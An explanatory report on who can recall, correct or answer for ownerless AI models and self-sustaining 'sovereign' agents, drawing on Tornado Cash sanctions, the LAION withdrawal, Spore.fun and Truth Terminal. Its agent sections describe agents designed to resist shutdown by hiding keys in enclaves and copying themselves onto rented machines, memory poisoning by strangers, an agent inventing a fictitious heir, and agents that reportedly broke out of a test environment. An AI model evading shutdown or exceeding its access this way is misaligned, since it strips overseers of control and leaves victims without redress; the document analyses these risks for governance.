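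Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's username and the model's name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports that after an author deletes an account, someone else can register the same username and recreate the model's old address. Software that relies on the name alone could then download a stranger's model, which can be more dangerous than finding no file. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse*, by the researchers who identified the problem, says they reported it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face but still consider it a threat.

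PyPI's administrators spend up to six weeks trying to reach an owner before they give a package's name to someone else. But someone who reuses a deleted account's name can take over without showing any work or getting anyone's agreement. App builders can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of the model or specifying an exact version. If the company in version A of the dosing case did neither, and the DAO deleted its account and someone else took its name, the app could start giving patients advice from a model the company had never tested.

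## Can a model that nobody owns be recalled or corrected?

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can quickly recall or correct it, because every user depends on those servers. With an ownerless model, an authority may have the legal power to order a recall but find nobody able to carry it out.

### The steps of a recall

| Step | What has to happen | When the model has no owner |
|---|---|---|
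| Detect | Someone connects an error or injury to the model | Possible, but complaints have no common address, so a pattern is easy to miss |
| Decide | Someone judges the fault serious enough to stop use | Each model hub, host and app builder decides separately |
| Notify | The people who run the model hear about the fault | Only public warnings are possible, since nobody has a list of users |
| Stop supply | Websites stop offering the model | Works on the sites that cooperate |
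| Disable copies | Everyone who has a copy deletes it or stops running it | Depends on each holder |
| Verify | Someone checks how many copies are still in use | Fails, because nobody knows how many there were |

Suppose that in version B of the dosing case, where volunteers run the DAO's model, three patients in different countries get the same wrong dose. Each tells a doctor, but no doctor hears about the other two patients. If a pharmacist eventually spots the pattern, the DAO's members could vote for a recall, but their vote would not bind the volunteers. One volunteer might stop running the model at once, while another might keep running it after deciding that the fault doesn't matter to people who use it for translation.

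Some of these problems come from open weights and would exist even if the model had an owner. Z.ai, for example, can't delete the copies of GLM-5.3 that other people have downloaded. The lack of an owner matters most for deciding whether to recall or correct the model and for warning its users. Users would probably take a safety notice from Z.ai seriously, but they have less reason to trust a warning about an anonymous model, because it comes from a stranger who may be wrong.

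### Copied, hosted and split models

When people can copy the weights freely, a recall has to reach everyone who has a copy. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that governments could still intervene where a model is run for large numbers of people, because that takes specialized chips, which are usually in data centers and cost more than most people can afford. The argument is weaker for small models. A single answer is enough to harm a patient, and a good gaming computer can run Teutonic-I, whose parameters take up about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

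A network of hosts, like the one in version B, lets people use a model without downloading it. If every host has a complete copy, any one of them can keep running it after the others leave. But users still have to find the hosts, usually through a website or directory, and the hosts may expect payment. Kryś and colleagues point out that most such networks also depend on a central server or an organization that assigns the work.

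In a true peer-to-peer network, members coordinate directly, and when one machine fails, a new one can get what it needs from the others. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network could train or run a model with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They add that developers of decentralized AI recognize this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. No training network was fully decentralized when they wrote in 2025. The training of Covenant-72B, released the next year, wasn't either, because it relied on Covenant AI, on a validator and on Cloudflare's storage.

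The third possibility is to split the model into slices so that no participant has all of it, as Macrocosmos did in its Orion-100B test. A split model can in principle be stopped without reaching every participant, because a question has to pass through every slice in order. If everyone who holds one slice leaves or deletes it, the remaining participants can't produce an answer.

Suppose a model has n slices, r hosts hold each slice, and each host independently agrees to leave with probability p. The chance that the model stops is

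1 − (1 − pʳ)ⁿ.

With ten slices and five hosts for each, the network has 50 hosts. If each host has an 80% chance of agreeing to leave, the model has about a 98% chance of stopping. If each host had a complete copy instead, all 50 would have to leave to stop the model, and the chance of that would be about 0.001%.

Real hosts would not decide independently, and those who wanted to continue could make spare copies of a slice that was becoming rare. They would have a good reason to keep spares anyway, because otherwise five unreliable hosts could shut down a useful model. Hosts also lose the ability to stop the model by withdrawing once anyone has collected all the slices. Macrocosmos ran every machine in its own test, so it could presumably have collected them. A split model can be stopped only if its designers keep it split from the start of training and never publish the whole model.

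### What happened to withdrawn data and models

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions, that developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. The list has a known publisher, the nonprofit LAION (2023), which took it offline on December 19, the day the report came out. LAION asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

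LAION (2024) says it had heard about the report only a day earlier, from Bloomberg, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months. Two child-protection organizations then gave it about 16 million hashes, short codes that identify known abuse images or their addresses. LAION matched these against its own records to find suspect links without opening them. It removed 2,236, many of which were probably already dead, and released a cleaned list of 5.5 billion links on August 30, 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal.

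People with old copies could compare them with the new list and delete anything not on it, without downloading everything again. The comparison didn't reveal which links were illegal, because LAION had also removed tens of millions of other links. Anyone who wants the new list must state their affiliation, which would make it easier to contact users in a future recall. LAION urged everyone to switch, but it couldn't force them to or check who had.

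Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway seemed to follow this advice when it removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. Campaigners whose article appears in the AI Incident Database thought Runway was responding to their questions.

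More than a year later, Hugging Face still listed the copy that users had uploaded afterwards with a figure of 2.36 million, probably its downloads in the previous month. That figure would include automatic downloads by software, so it isn't a count of people. Runway's withdrawal didn't end the model's use, but this wasn't a determined attempt to eliminate the model, because Runway removed only its own version and Hugging Face let the copy stay.

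Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, went further. In May 2025 it announced that it would remove all models made to imitate real people, after payment companies pressed it to change its content rules. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of people joined a group that saved these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The article doesn't establish how often anyone used the copies, so the ban may have reduced use even though much of the collection survived.

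### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

The best measurements of what happens when a government tries to stop ownerless software come from Tornado Cash. On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned it, which prohibited Americans from using it. The sanctions could discourage people from using the immutable pools but could not shut them down, and the pools kept working throughout.

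Many people stopped using Tornado Cash after the sanctions. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that average weekly deposits on the Ethereum blockchain fell by 74%, from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that activity fell by more than 90% within a month on each of the three blockchains it examined. The New York Fed's figure is probably smaller because its pre-sanctions average includes Tornado Cash's first months, when the service had few users.

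The money in the pools fell too, by 59% between the end of June and the end of September 2022, according to figures in *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data. But Brownworth and colleagues found that by the end of 2023, the average amount in every pool except the one for the largest deposits had risen above its level before the sanctions.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2024 that the immutable pools were not property. Judge Willett, writing for the court, also rejected the Treasury's fallback arguments that the pools were "contracts" and "services", both of which its regulations count as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and that a user of an immutable program has nobody on the other side. The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending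 machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. Willett thought the pools were tools for providing a service, not services themselves, because they involve no human effort.

He acknowledged that leaving some uncontrollable technology outside the Treasury's powers has real disadvantages, but said only Congress could change the law. He also noted that the sanctions had not physically stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

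OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. OFAC (2025) gave no reason in its official notice, but the Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues" in its announcement, according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). The developer Roman Semenov stayed on the list, so authorities can evidently keep sanctions on a person after lifting them from software they helped write.

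Researchers disagree about how quickly people came back. Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data end in June 2025, saw no clear rebound in weekly activity. Bitquery reports that deposits on Ethereum rose by 69% in April 2025, the first full month after the delisting. Most of the growth came after June 2025, which may explain part of the difference. Deposits averaged 43 a day in the second half of 2024, 77 in the first half of 2025 and 159 in the second half.

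July 2026 was Tornado Cash's busiest month ever, with 11,419 deposits. But almost two-thirds of these were of the smallest permitted size, and together they made up only 0.6% of the money deposited. It also had about a third fewer depositors than before the sanctions. The sanctions therefore seem to have had a longer-lasting effect on who used Tornado Cash than on how much it was used.

### Who would make a correction, and who would accept it

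Any competent volunteer could afford to retrain an ownerless model, so several may publish different repairs. A company that owns its model can declare one version official, whereas a DAO would have to put the choice to a vote, and most of its token holders could not tell which version gives the right doses.

Someone with medical expertise would have to certify a version. For example, a pharmacists' association could test it on a fixed set of questions and publish the results along with the file's hash. Anyone could then check that their copy matched the tested file. The association would need money to do this, and it might be liable in negligence if it approved a dangerous version. A company that sells a dosing app has a stronger reason to pay for testing, but it may not want to share the results with competitors.

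Users also need a reason to switch to a repaired version. Many developers leave abandoned code in their projects for years, and someone who uses the DAO's model to write letters gains nothing from corrected dosing advice. A repaired version would spread faster if it were also better at other tasks, or if the hub offered it by default. LAION's method of cleaning old copies helped by making the correction less work.

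In one well-known case, a community without an owner reversed what its own system had done. In 2016, people put about $150 million worth of ether into The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum smart contracts. In June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from moving the ether elsewhere for about a month.

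Nobody could repair the fund's contracts, so Ethereum's developers wrote new software for the whole network. It moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. On July 20, most of the people running the network switched to the new software, an event called a hard fork. A minority rejected it and continued with the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the ether.

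Brownworth and colleagues note that Tornado Cash's pools also could not be altered or removed unless Ethereum itself changed. Ethereum did not make that change, which would have required a fork, a drastic step that affects every user. Many people who disliked money laundering would still have objected to rewriting Ethereum to stop it.

The 2016 Ethereum fork succeeded partly because a ledger is useful only if other people use the same one. Once exchanges and most users had moved, anyone who stayed on the old chain had fewer people to transact with. An old copy of a downloaded model, by contrast, works as well as before even when everyone else has switched. A network such as Bittensor is closer to Ethereum. If its validators paid only for work on the corrected version, miners would have to adopt it or lose their income.

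### Designs that keep some control after release

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, propose a way to publish a model without giving up control of it. Anyone could download the model, but each question would need the owner's permission, and without it the model would give a useless answer. To get permission, the user's software would send the owner a code derived from the question, and the owner would use a secret key to turn that code into a permission. The owner could recall every copy by refusing to issue more permissions.

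The scheme works only if someone with all the model's parameters can't build a version that runs without permission. Cheng and colleagues make this a requirement, and ordinary open weights don't meet it. The scheme also needs someone to hold the key. If a DAO disappeared with its key, every copy would stop, including those people were using safely. That may be better than leaving a dangerous medical model running with nobody in charge, but a user who depends on the model might disagree. Even if the model still had an owner, the owner couldn't alter a published copy, so a correction would require a new version.

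A developer can fingerprint a model before release by training it to give unusual answers to secret questions. If an app later gives those answers, it probably runs that model or something based on it. In a recall, this could help find businesses still using a faulty version, even if they have renamed it. However, a fingerprint can't stop a model from running, and nobody can use it to find a copy on a private computer. Further training may also weaken it. The fingerprint is useless if everyone who knows the secret questions has disappeared, so a DAO that wanted to help victims would have to leave the questions with someone it trusted.

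Sanctions law may encourage developers to build systems that nobody can fix, because the ability to repair software can be a reason for sanctions and the lack of it a defense. The law firm BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, suggests that the ruling would not protect DAOs that retain some control over their software. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* says that a DAO could expose its smart contracts to sanctions by making them upgradable, even where legislation requires it to do so.

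### Which control points reduce use

A control point is a person or service whose refusal would stop or limit a system. The sanctions on Tornado Cash had the most effect on the control points closest to its users. Its main websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions with the sanctioned addresses. Many users also relied on relayers, who submit withdrawals for a fee so that users can hide their identity. Seven of the ten largest relayers never came back, according to Bitquery.

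Pressure worked less well on the companies and individuals who process Ethereum's transactions. Brownworth and colleagues studied twelve large "builders", who choose which transactions to include in each new block of the ledger and who together built about 79% of the blocks. Some began excluding Tornado Cash transactions in August 2023, after a trial court had upheld the sanctions. Two builders then built more than half of the blocks that included them. The transactions still went through, because each needed only one builder willing to include it.

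The sanctions reduced total use of Ethereum's privacy services and moved some activity to one that does more to keep out stolen money. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) found that average daily transactions across all these services fell by 48% during the sanctions. The share handled by Railgun, which checks deposits against lists of suspicious addresses, grew from 13% in 2022 to 71% in 2025.

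Pressure might affect an AI model differently, because Tornado Cash depends on having many users. It hides each user among the others, so everyone who leaves makes it less useful to those who stay. A downloaded model works without other users. Pressure on websites and payments should therefore work best against a network that has to attract users and pay its hosts. When one hub removes a model that people can download for free, the file mostly moves to another address, as happened after Civitai's ban. Similarly, the court order against the Ooki DAO's website closed one way of reaching the software, which kept running.

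The most effective way to control a model is probably through the businesses that build on it. They have customers, insurers and regulators, and many patients would encounter the DAO's model only through an app. If those businesses stop using it, most people will not go looking for the weights. Companies that rent out powerful chips could also refuse to run a faulty model for large audiences, though they would first have to know what their customers were running.

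All such pressure also affects lawful users. Wu and Bear cite a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimating that about 70% of the money passing through Tornado Cash before the sanctions was not illicit. One of the users who sued had donated to Ukraine's war effort through it because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. Another started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity with his home address. OFAC let people apply for licenses to recover money from the pools, but this did not restore their privacy.

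Wu and Bear cite another study, which found that attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents through mid-2025. The share of depositors who had received their funds from centralized exchanges, which generally check their customers' identities, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to less than 3% afterwards. Wu and Bear conclude that the sanctions drove away legitimate users while criminals adapted.

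This is a serious objection to using the same methods against an AI model that some people misuse, such as the one Audnai advertised for cyberattacks. It has less force when the model itself is faulty. Nobody wants a wrong dose, so a warning would help lawful users, and few people would have reason to get around it. The response can also be narrower than a ban. The company in version A could block dosing questions in its app, and the hub could put a warning and a link to a corrected version on the model's page. Everyone else could keep using the model to translate or write. In version B, the volunteers who saw the warning could install the correction, but a patient couldn't tell whether the machine answering their question had it.

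## Who answers for an AI agent that keeps running after its owner is gone?

A sovereign agent is an AI agent built so that nobody can take its money or stop it. Unlike a downloaded model, which does nothing until somebody runs it, a sovereign agent could in principle keep trading or selling advice for years after its owner dies. The best-documented attempts to build one still depended on people, but most of the necessary parts exist.

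### How a sovereign agent works

The agent needs a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend the money in it, and no bank checks who they are or whether they are human.

The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, so that its makers can't get the key. An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the computer's operator can't read or change. The agent's software creates the key inside the enclave, so no person sees it. The enclave also issues a cryptographic proof of which program it is running, which lets customers check that nobody has replaced the program.

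The agent rents processors through networks such as Phala, whose members supply computers in return for tokens. It can run an open-weight model on those processors or pay to use a model through a service that accepts cryptocurrency, such as OpenRouter.

It also has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express this condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry,

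where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs are for running the model, using other software, renting computers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. They cite one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running that model all week would cost $168, which would leave $32 for everything else.

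An agent that pays its own costs but runs on a single host stops when the host switches it off. It becomes much harder to stop if it can rent new machines and copy itself onto them faster than people shut the copies down. To keep running, it would also have to adapt when websites change their rules or it loses its source of income. Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility, although in April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance jobs, but agents have improved a great deal since then.

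### Who could still stop one

| Part | How it resists control | Who could still stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | Nobody can spend the money without the key | Issuers of stablecoins, who can freeze them; exchanges, which can refuse to convert the money |
| Enclave | The machine's operator can't read the key or change the program | The operator, by switching the machine off; the developers, if they kept a way in |
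| Rented computers | The agent can move to another host | Each host, for its own machines |
| Language model | The agent can run its own copy of an open-weight model | The company that runs the model, if the agent buys answers instead |
| Income | The agent can look for other work | Customers, token buyers, and the websites where it finds them |

An enclave keeps the operator from tampering with the agent, but someone can still switch off the machine it runs on. Finding that machine is difficult because, as Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Sovereign Agents*, people who rent out their computers can't see what an enclave on them is doing. If the machine holds the only copy of the key to the agent's money, switching it off also locks up money that a victim might have collected.

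Many supposedly autonomous agents are much easier to control than a fully independent agent would be. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven platforms for such agents and found that none made them fully independent of their hosts. It calls today's agents "autonomous only in name". A typical agent is a small program on its developer's server that sends each decision to a company's model. Some developers have impersonated their own agents to make money.

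### How ownerless Spore.fun and Truth Terminal were

On December 25, 2024, Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents must raise money to keep running. Each agent runs in an enclave, issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes the token on X and uses the proceeds to rent the computer it runs on. If the total value of its tokens reaches $500,000, the agent can create offspring with randomly altered settings. If it doesn't reach that target within a set time, such as 14 days, its program shuts it down and any remaining money goes into a common fund.

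In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the tokens on the blockchain and interviewed the core developers twice. The agent had 13 descendants over four more generations, starting with two named Adam and Eve. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

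The agents Adam and Eve had identical code but soon behaved differently. When a developer suggested giving their offspring features proposed by the community, Adam posted that it wanted none, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute this to the different conversations stored in the agents' memories. Strangers could also plant content in those memories, and they got one agent to repeat an insult by saying it many times. A person who launches such an agent therefore can't fully predict what it will do later, even if nobody changes its code.

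The agents also needed a lot of human help. Automated traders bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, which deprived the young agents of money, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), token holders voted on the traits of an agent's offspring. X could suspend any agent's account, and it required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools.

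Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts of whether the developers could stop the agents. In 2025 they reported that the developers had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will, but in their 2026 paper they write that even the developers can't terminate an agent or get its private keys. The earlier account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the developers. Both could be partly true, since a developer might be able to stop an agent but not take its money. Either way, anyone harmed by a Spore.fun agent could first seek redress from Tong and Phala, who designed the experiment and kept repairing it.

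Truth Terminal was even less independent. The researcher Andy Ayrey trained it from an open-weight Llama model and gave it limited autonomy to post on X, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In 2024 it persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in bitcoin. Its supporters then launched a token called GOAT, whose total value briefly reached $1 billion. The Daily Dot reported in October 2024 that Truth Terminal's wallet held nearly $500,000, mostly donated by token traders.

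But the bot could only write text. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)". By early 2025 he had decided to set up a foundation, according to CryptoRank. The wallet, which held more than 500 kinds of token, was then worth $43 million on paper, but selling many of them would have destroyed their price. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey sold one holding privately, on condition that the buyer hold the tokens responsibly. It is unclear whether a foundation has taken over the wallet. Meanwhile, a claimant could sue Ayrey, whose name is public and who could move the money.

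The agent tee_hee_he temporarily came closer to real independence. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), an enclave created and held the credentials for its X account and wallet, so no developer could act as the agent during the experiment. A timed release then let people recover the credentials.

An agent can also act without permission and still have an owner. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and got into Hugging Face's network, but Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes that their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have shut the agents down. None of these agents was fully ownerless, but the newsletter's author has met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release self-sustaining agents on purpose.

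### Feral agents and their heirs

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) compares an agent that has lost its owner to a feral animal, a domesticated animal that now lives wild. A feral cat hunts well because it is healthy, and free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. Similarly, an ownerless agent could do harm by being good at making money. Nobody would notice if its behavior drifted, and any behavior that kept it solvent would tend to persist.

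The comparison has limits, because a cat can catch its own food, while an agent must keep paying people for computing power and may stop running if hosts refuse its money. But an agent that runs out of money is only paused, and anyone could restart it decades later by adding funds to its wallet. Hu and Fangting also point out that governments can kill feral animals, but it may be impossible to delete an agent on a blockchain.

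ERC-42424 is an imaginary rule for AI agents whose owners die. It is a work of speculative design, which explores a possible future by making an object from it, in this case a draft technical standard for Ethereum dated February 20, 2035. The rule requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a community fund.

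Hu and Fangting then describe how their own rule could be abused. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agent. Someone who secretly held a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the income. Worst of all, an heir could profit from having the owner killed. Requiring more witnesses and a waiting period would reduce these risks, but would also bring back the registrars and courts that blockchains were meant to avoid.

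An agent could also inherit itself by hiring people to pass identity checks on its behalf, creating a fictitious human and naming that human as its heir. The records would then show a lawful owner who does not exist. The most basic problem is that the rule binds only agents whose makers adopt it, so someone who wanted to release an ownerless agent would leave it out.

Giving an agent permission that expires would avoid the need to prove its owner's death. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system in which a human authorizes an agent for a limited time and answers for what it does. If the human died, the permission would lapse unless someone renewed it. The lapse would matter only if hosts and businesses refused to deal with unauthorized agents.

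Hyperdimensional proposes permanent identifiers for all agents, including those with no human behind them. Criminal agents could be blacklisted by businesses and have their assets frozen, while law-abiding agents could keep working. Hyperdimensional opposes a complete ban because it would leave agents with crime as their only source of income. That may be true of agents already at large, but it is a weak argument against punishing the people who release them.

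### What the law does with ownerless things

An owner's death rarely leaves property without an owner. An agent's code and money would normally pass to the dead person's estate and then to the heirs, even if they had never heard of the agent. Similarly, people who lose a key still own what it controls, and a DAO still has members after they stop voting. Many of the agents that Hu and Fangting call ownerless would therefore have a legal owner with no control over them.

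| Situation | Who gets title | What liability comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner dies and leaves heirs | The estate, then the heirs | The estate pays the owner's debts; heirs normally risk only what they inherit |
| An owner in England dies without heirs, or an English company dissolves | The Crown, under a rule called *bona vacantia* (ownerless goods) | Debts come out of a dead person's estate first; the Crown can disclaim a dissolved company's property |
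| The owner deliberately abandons the property | In general, the first person who takes possession and means to keep it | The new owner answers for their own conduct from then on |
| A wild animal has no owner | Whoever captures it | The keeper of a dangerous animal is generally liable for injuries it causes, even without carelessness |

The first person to take custody of an abandoned agent, as Fagan proposes, would therefore not normally owe anything for harm the agent had already caused. Maritime law makes an exception for collisions, where the victim's claim can follow the ship to a new owner, even one who did nothing wrong. A similar rule for agents would let victims claim the money in an agent's wallet regardless of who took it over, without putting that person's own money at risk.

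Acquiring ownership by capture also requires control. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court held that a hunter did not own a fox merely by chasing it, so another man could kill and keep it. A court could declare someone the owner of an agent, but the ruling would not give that person a key held in a secure enclave.

In English law, letting a dangerous animal go doesn't end its keeper's liability. Under the Animals Act 1971, a person who stops owning or possessing an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. Someone who takes the animal in only to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not become its keeper. This is stricter than the position Hu and Fangting describe, in which nobody is responsible for harm done by feral animals.

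This would be a better model for AI agents than the rules on abandoned property. The person who launched an agent would stay liable until a named successor accepted it, so they would gain nothing by walking away. A volunteer could also shut the agent down without taking on its liabilities. Applying such a rule to software would take new legislation, and the rule wouldn't help if the person was anonymous.

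If the launcher dies, a victim may still have a claim against the estate. Suppose one of the 40 voters in the fictional dosing case puts the DAO's model into a sovereign agent, carelessly lets it sell medical advice and then dies. The agent later gives the patient the wrong dose. Both English and Californian law allow a claim for a dead person's carelessness even when the injury happens after the death. But California generally requires the claimant to sue within a year of the death, so a claim would be too late if the agent first harmed someone two years after the launcher died.

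An owner might also want an agent to keep running after they die. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) built a website where people draft instructions for an agent that would act for them forever after their death, though the agents exist only in simulation. People can already leave money to a trust, where a court can replace the trustee or hold them liable for misusing the money, but Hu and Long's design deliberately has no trustee.

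### Whether an agent could be a legal person

So far, the law does not let an AI agent answer for itself, though in theory it could when no human answers for the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal in 2024 rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline had to compensate a customer the chatbot had misled.

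Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a limited liability company could give an AI system most of the powers of a legal person without any new law. Someone forms a company, writes an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever the AI system decides, transfers the system to the company, and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property, make contracts and be sued, but only the software directs it. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) explains that the rules for forming such a company don't explicitly require human agency.

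Under many state laws, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override such a rule, but a court might disagree.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control a company in this way, but considered it dangerous. He expected such companies to do best at crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is an advantage. He also thought they would be hard to stop, because governments often don't know who controls a company, and a company can move to a place with looser rules.

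These are good reasons not to allow companies without a human controller. For a victim, though, such a company could be better than an anonymous wallet, because the company would have a registered name and an address for court papers.

A Cayman Islands foundation company is a less extreme option. Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025) recommends using one as the legal entity behind an AI system. The company can exist without members, but it still needs directors, a supervisor and a licensed secretary, so a court would have someone to contact.

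Other proposals would give AI systems only some of the rights and duties of a person. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, such limited personality aims to leave someone liable when harm can't be traced to a particular human's fault. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that the European Commission's expert group advised against such status in 2019. It adds that other writers would require the AI to carry insurance and make its creators liable only for egregious conduct. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes the work of Joffrey Baeyaert, who prefers limited recognition in particular fields, with humans still ultimately liable.

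*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that would each act as the legal identity of a group of AI agents. A-corps would have human owners, who would normally risk only what they invested.

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws probably wouldn't prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person would be the company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from managing companies or owning property.

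### What an injured person would gain

Making an agent a legal person would give the patient a named defendant. If the law also held the agent strictly liable, the patient could win a judgment without proving that any human had been careless. That would help when the launcher is dead or unknown.

But the judgment would be worth only what the agent owned. If it had as much money as the original Spore.fun agent had in May 2025, it could pay about 11% of the patient's $1,000,000 loss. The patient might not be able to collect even that if only the agent could release the key. Any tokens the agent had issued would help little, because their price would probably collapse once a court ordered a sale.

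The agent's lack of a body matters more for orders and punishments than for compensation. A court can jail a company director who ignores an injunction, but it can't jail software. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and this works because human guardians act for the river and the government set up a fund for it. An agent whose owner has disappeared may have no guardian and no fund.

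Personhood could also leave the patient worse off. Today the patient can sue the person who carelessly launched the agent. If only the agent were legally responsible, that person could put $1,000 in its wallet, keep any profits it sent back and leave victims to share what remained. An A-corp would pose a milder version of this risk, unless its owners also remained liable for their own carelessness.

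Insurance would help the patient more than legal personhood for the agent would, and a law could require the person who launches the agent to buy that insurance.

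## Who could be made to answer when no defendant is left?

In version B of the dosing case, where the patient reached the DAO's model through volunteers, the treasury covers $200,000 and nobody may owe the remaining $800,000. Lawmakers could give victims someone to claim from when every ordinary defendant is missing, protected or unable to pay. They could require a named person for every model, make hosts liable, demand money in advance, set up a compensation fund or appoint a caretaker. Governments have tried similar measures for hit-and-run drivers, abandoned oil wells and polluted land, with very different results.

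### A named person for every model

The simplest proposal would bar hubs from listing a model, and companies from hosting it for the public, until somebody had accepted responsibility for it under a verified name. The hub would check an identity document and keep an address for court papers. It could keep the name confidential unless a court ordered otherwise, so developers could still publish under pseudonyms. Hubs would pay for the checks, and developers would give up some privacy.

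Online shopping already works roughly like this. Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes marketplaces collect a trader's name, address and proof of identity before the trader can sell to consumers. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act requires similar checks on sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue in a year. A law on AI models could similarly spare hobbyists by applying only above a certain number of downloads.

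But a named party may be unable to pay. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes this problem with oil wells, which usually have a named operator. Anadarko took over an oil field in New Mexico in the 1960s. Much of the field then passed through six other companies before reaching a small firm called Remnant Oil in 2017. Remnant soon filed for bankruptcy. It and a related company hold wells that could cost the state $67 million to clean up, but have set aside about $1.5 million. New Mexico had historically approved such transfers automatically if the buyer had a bond and followed the rules on inactive wells. A DAO could likewise nominate a member or company with no assets.

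The law could keep the first person liable until a successor with enough money or insurance takes over. This wouldn't stop an anonymous developer from sharing a file outside the hubs, though far fewer people would find it there. Having a named person would help a little even if they had no money, because people who noticed wrong doses would know where to report them.

### Hosts that can't name anyone

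A stricter law would make a hub, host or seller of computing power pay when it can't identify the person responsible for a model. EU product law already does this to some distributors, but it seldom applies to sites that offer free models. Lawmakers would also have to narrow the protections that hosts have in both the EU and the United States. Hosts would bear the cost first, then pass it on to their customers through higher prices.

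The closest precedent is the American law on hazardous waste sites, known as Superfund. Since 1980 it has let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pursue a site's current owner, its owner when the dumping happened, the companies that sent waste there, and the transporters who chose the site. The EPA doesn't have to prove carelessness, and it can usually collect the whole cost from any one of them. Someone who buys polluted land can owe millions for waste that a vanished company left behind. By the EPA's long-standing estimate, responsible parties have paid for about 70% of clean-up work. The law covers cleaning the land but does not compensate people the waste made ill.

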